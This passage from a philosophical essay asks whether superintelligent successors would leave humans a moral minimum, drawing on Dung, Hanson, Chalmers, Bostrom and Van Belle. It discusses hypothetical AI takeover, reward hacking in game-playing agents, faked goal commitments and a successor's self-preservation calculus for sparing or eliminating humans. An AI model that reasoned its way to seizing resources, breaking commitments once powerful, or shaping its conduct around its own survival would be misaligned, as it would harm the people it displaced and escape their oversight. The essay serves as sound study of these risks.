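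In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers that the ability to revise a goal does not give a machine a motive to revise it. A machine that wants only to make paperclips can foresee that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what they recommended. Dung also points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify. Some programs trained this way on video games learned to collect points by going in circles indefinitely. Becoming better at earning the reward did not make them aim at anything more sensible. He leaves open whether just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have.

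Some historical evidence suggests that intelligence and morality go together. Dung mentions that, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed, very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But these scientists had ordinary human sympathies, and many were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, so their example is weak evidence about a mind without such ties.

Williams's account of deliberation helps explain why both sides are partly right. On his account, reflection can change what someone wants, sometimes drastically, but it has to start from something they already care about. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A successor that wanted knowledge, company and fairness would have to work out how these fitted together, and might conclude that it should respect a minimum for humans. The sand-counter has only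 one goal, so it has no other goal to weigh against it. Whether a successor would accept the minimum therefore depends heavily on the motives it starts with, as well as on how well it reasons.

Some realists hope that the moral truth itself could give a successor a motive to comply. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objectively correct values whether or not its designers want it to. But *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains that realism is not enough, because any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. The paper calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

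The last condition requires a strong form of moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. (Williams's claim is about reasons, not judgments.) Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

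Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it had not made a sincere moral judgment, perhaps because it did not really understand the word "wrong". That changes how we should describe the machine, but it does not prevent the killing.

### Why a more moral successor might be more dangerous

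Suppose a successor always does what it thinks morality requires. If it were a utilitarian, it would take the ten humans' energy in the 100-unit example, even if it had grown fond of them. If it accepted Nussbaum's minimum, it would leave them their 10 units. A lazy successor that cared only about its own comfort and was content with 90 units would also leave them their 10, so the humans would be safer with it than with the utilitarian.

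Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* raises a related worry about machines designed to be friendly. To look after us reliably, they would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have plans that can fail and relationships that can go badly. They would therefore have to be rational agents, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge, though not necessarily on values that favour humans. The machines might discover a cosmic purpose, or a God to whom we are irrelevant, and reluctantly set us aside. Even utilitarianism could lead them to do this. We could then be worse off than if we had never tried to make them friendly.

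Making a successor more moral protects humans only if it is more likely to reason its way to a moral minimum than to spare them for some other reason, such as affection. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that designers can give a successor an affection for humans that has a 90% chance of making it spare them. They can instead build it to follow its own moral reasoning, which they think has a 50% chance of leading it to accept a minimum. If it would take everything unless it accepted a minimum, choosing the moral successor lowers humans' chances of being spared from 90% to 50%. But if affection had only a 20% chance of working, the moral successor would be safer.

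Dung says that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause our extinction if extinction were morally good, but that we probably ought not to resist in that case. Someone who believes in a treatment floor could accept that the outcome would be good and still resist being killed to bring it about. The townspeople would also have a practical reason to resist, because the successor might be wrong about what morality requires.

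### Shared law

Hanson thinks we should worry less about whether successors share our values and more about whether they share our institutions. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to Chalmers, he says our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since allowed people with very different values to live together, because each side needs to know only what behaviour to expect from the other. Different values can even reduce conflict. For example, robots that prefer mountain views will not outbid us for houses by the sea.

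Hanson recommends that humans and machines live intermingled, so that many alliances include both. He also wants the same institutions, or nearly the same ones, to keep the peace between the groups and within each. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he says the most promising way to reduce conflict is strong legal enforcement of contracts. For example, humans could save for a long retirement or pay younger generations to preserve certain loyalties. Successors would be reluctant to break these contracts because that might weaken the contracts they relied on among themselves.

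Chalmers objects that successors' laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. He adds that whether successors would respect a stable legal system, or want anything we could pay them with, depends on their values and motives. If so, shared institutions can't fully replace shared values.

The comparison with ants is a little unfair to Hanson, because ants have never owned property or used courts, whereas humans would start out owning almost everything. If the same register recorded successors' property and humans' property, a rule that let successors seize human property might make all property less secure. But lawmakers can often deny one group legal protection while keeping it for others. In the nineteenth century, the United States broke many treaties with Native American nations while its courts went on enforcing contracts between settlers. Hanson advises against letting institutions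 treat humans and successors differently in order to prevent this, but successors would have to keep following that advice after they had gained the power to stop.

Property law would not guarantee a minimum standard of treatment. Hanson writes that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep. He argues that humans could avoid this fate because modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. But a townswoman who had no savings, or had lost them, would have nothing for the law to protect, so a successor could respect every contract in the town and still let her starve.

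Bostrom describes a stronger kind of commitment than a contract. An agent that can redesign itself could make keeping its promises one of its final goals, then let others inspect its mind to confirm the change. If a successor did this while it still needed human cooperation, it would have a motive to keep its promises even after it no longer needed us. This might solve the problem with Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise, under which humans had nothing left to bargain with once the successors were in control. But someone would have to tell a real change from a fake one in a mind far more capable than ours.

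### Inherited human values

Chalmers expects enhanced people and emulated minds to share our basic values, which might lead them to respect a moral minimum. Those values are imperfect, but at least we understand their imperfections well.

Even unchanged values could lead to different behaviour. Chalmers suggests that self-preservation might lead emulated minds to value other emulated minds more than biological humans do. The townspeople also value their own survival, so the same basic value could lead both sides to want the same power station. The differences could grow if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted an emulation's values after starting it up.

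Bostrom warns that a person's values could be corrupted during uploading, or later as the emulation ran and people enhanced it. Chalmers thinks that even good values might not survive a long series of improvements. In a crisis, for example, someone might have to build a powerful new system without time to get its values right.

Small risks add up over many generations. If each of the 49 generations in the earlier example of an intelligence explosion had a 99% chance of passing on its concern for unenhanced people, that concern would have only about a 61% chance of lasting through all of them. Bostrom argues, however, that agents usually have a reason to preserve their goals, since they are more likely to achieve what they want if their future selves still want it. Posthumans who loved their unenhanced grandparents would therefore want their own successors to care about those grandparents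 too. But Bostrom also observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, and posthumans might inherit this tendency.

Even inheriting our values would not guarantee that a successor complied with the minimum. The same human values have led people to build hospitals for strangers and to keep hens in cages. Whether a posthuman with those values protected the town would depend on whether it extended our concern for strangers to unenhanced people or came to see them as we see hens.

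### The example humans set

Some people hope that if humans treated animals better, successors would treat humans better. In one version, successors would learn from our behaviour. This is plausible for enhanced people, who would grow up with our habits, and for AIs that learn from human writing. It is much less plausible for a mind whose designers gave it a fixed goal such as counting sand.

Another version, that we would deserve whatever we had done to animals, is a poor justification for harming the townspeople. If our treatment of cattle is wrong, a successor should not copy it, and if it is right, the successor doesn't need our example to justify doing the same to us. The town also contains babies who have never eaten beef, and a treatment floor protects each of them separately. A successor could fairly call human meat-eaters hypocrites for demanding protection, but they could still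 have rights.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers how a sentient superintelligence might judge us. Van Belle compares our position with that of people who learn that aliens will arrive in 2040 and have already seen all our news and films. After reviewing work on the ethics of animals, extraterrestrial life and AI, Van Belle proposes eight principles that such beings might hold and gives each a level of confidence.

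| Principle | What a superintelligence might do or be like | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treat humans as it hopes its own successor will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | Be more compassionate and fair because it is more sentient | Low |
| Finer moral distinctions | Judge individuals separately from humanity as a whole | High |
| Greater moral variety | Be much better or much worse than any human | High |
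| Insurance | Preserve humans in case they have qualities it cannot reproduce | High |
| Precaution | Protect any being that might be sentient | High |
| Care for family | Give its makers special treatment | Low |
| Gradualism | Put its own needs above those of less sentient beings | High |

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the principles and that the confidence levels are subjective, meant mainly to invite discussion. The paper also assumes that a sentient superintelligence would have moral beliefs and act on them, which Bostrom and Dung give reason to doubt. The table is better read as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

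Several of the principles would give humans less than a moral minimum. A successor could satisfy the insurance principle by preserving a few thousand humans and letting everyone else die. Van Belle points out that British law applies the precautionary principle to lobsters and octopuses, but people in Britain still eat both. Gradualism would let the digital minds put their own need for energy ahead of the town's.

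Van Belle also recommends training AI on less hateful and violent material, and drafts a scorecard that gives humanity very high marks for investing in AI and poor marks for thinking about AI's moral consequences. Better training material might well affect what an AI learned to value. The scorecard is a less promising source of protection, because if the minimum depended on those marks, people would have to earn basic rights such as the right not to starve, which nobody should have to do.

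Recurprocity is the most interesting of the eight because it could give even a selfish successor a reason to spare us. In the 100-unit example, the successor has a life worth 2,000 if it takes everything and 1,800 if it spares the ten humans. Suppose a more powerful being will later arrive and may destroy the successor before it can enjoy any of this. If sparing the humans raised the successor's chance of survival from 80% to 90%, its expected welfare would rise from 1,600 to 1,620, so it should spare them.

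But the more powerful being might not care how its predecessor had behaved. The successor could also protect itself more directly by preventing anyone from ever building a more powerful being. If it succeeded, it would no longer have this reason to spare the humans.
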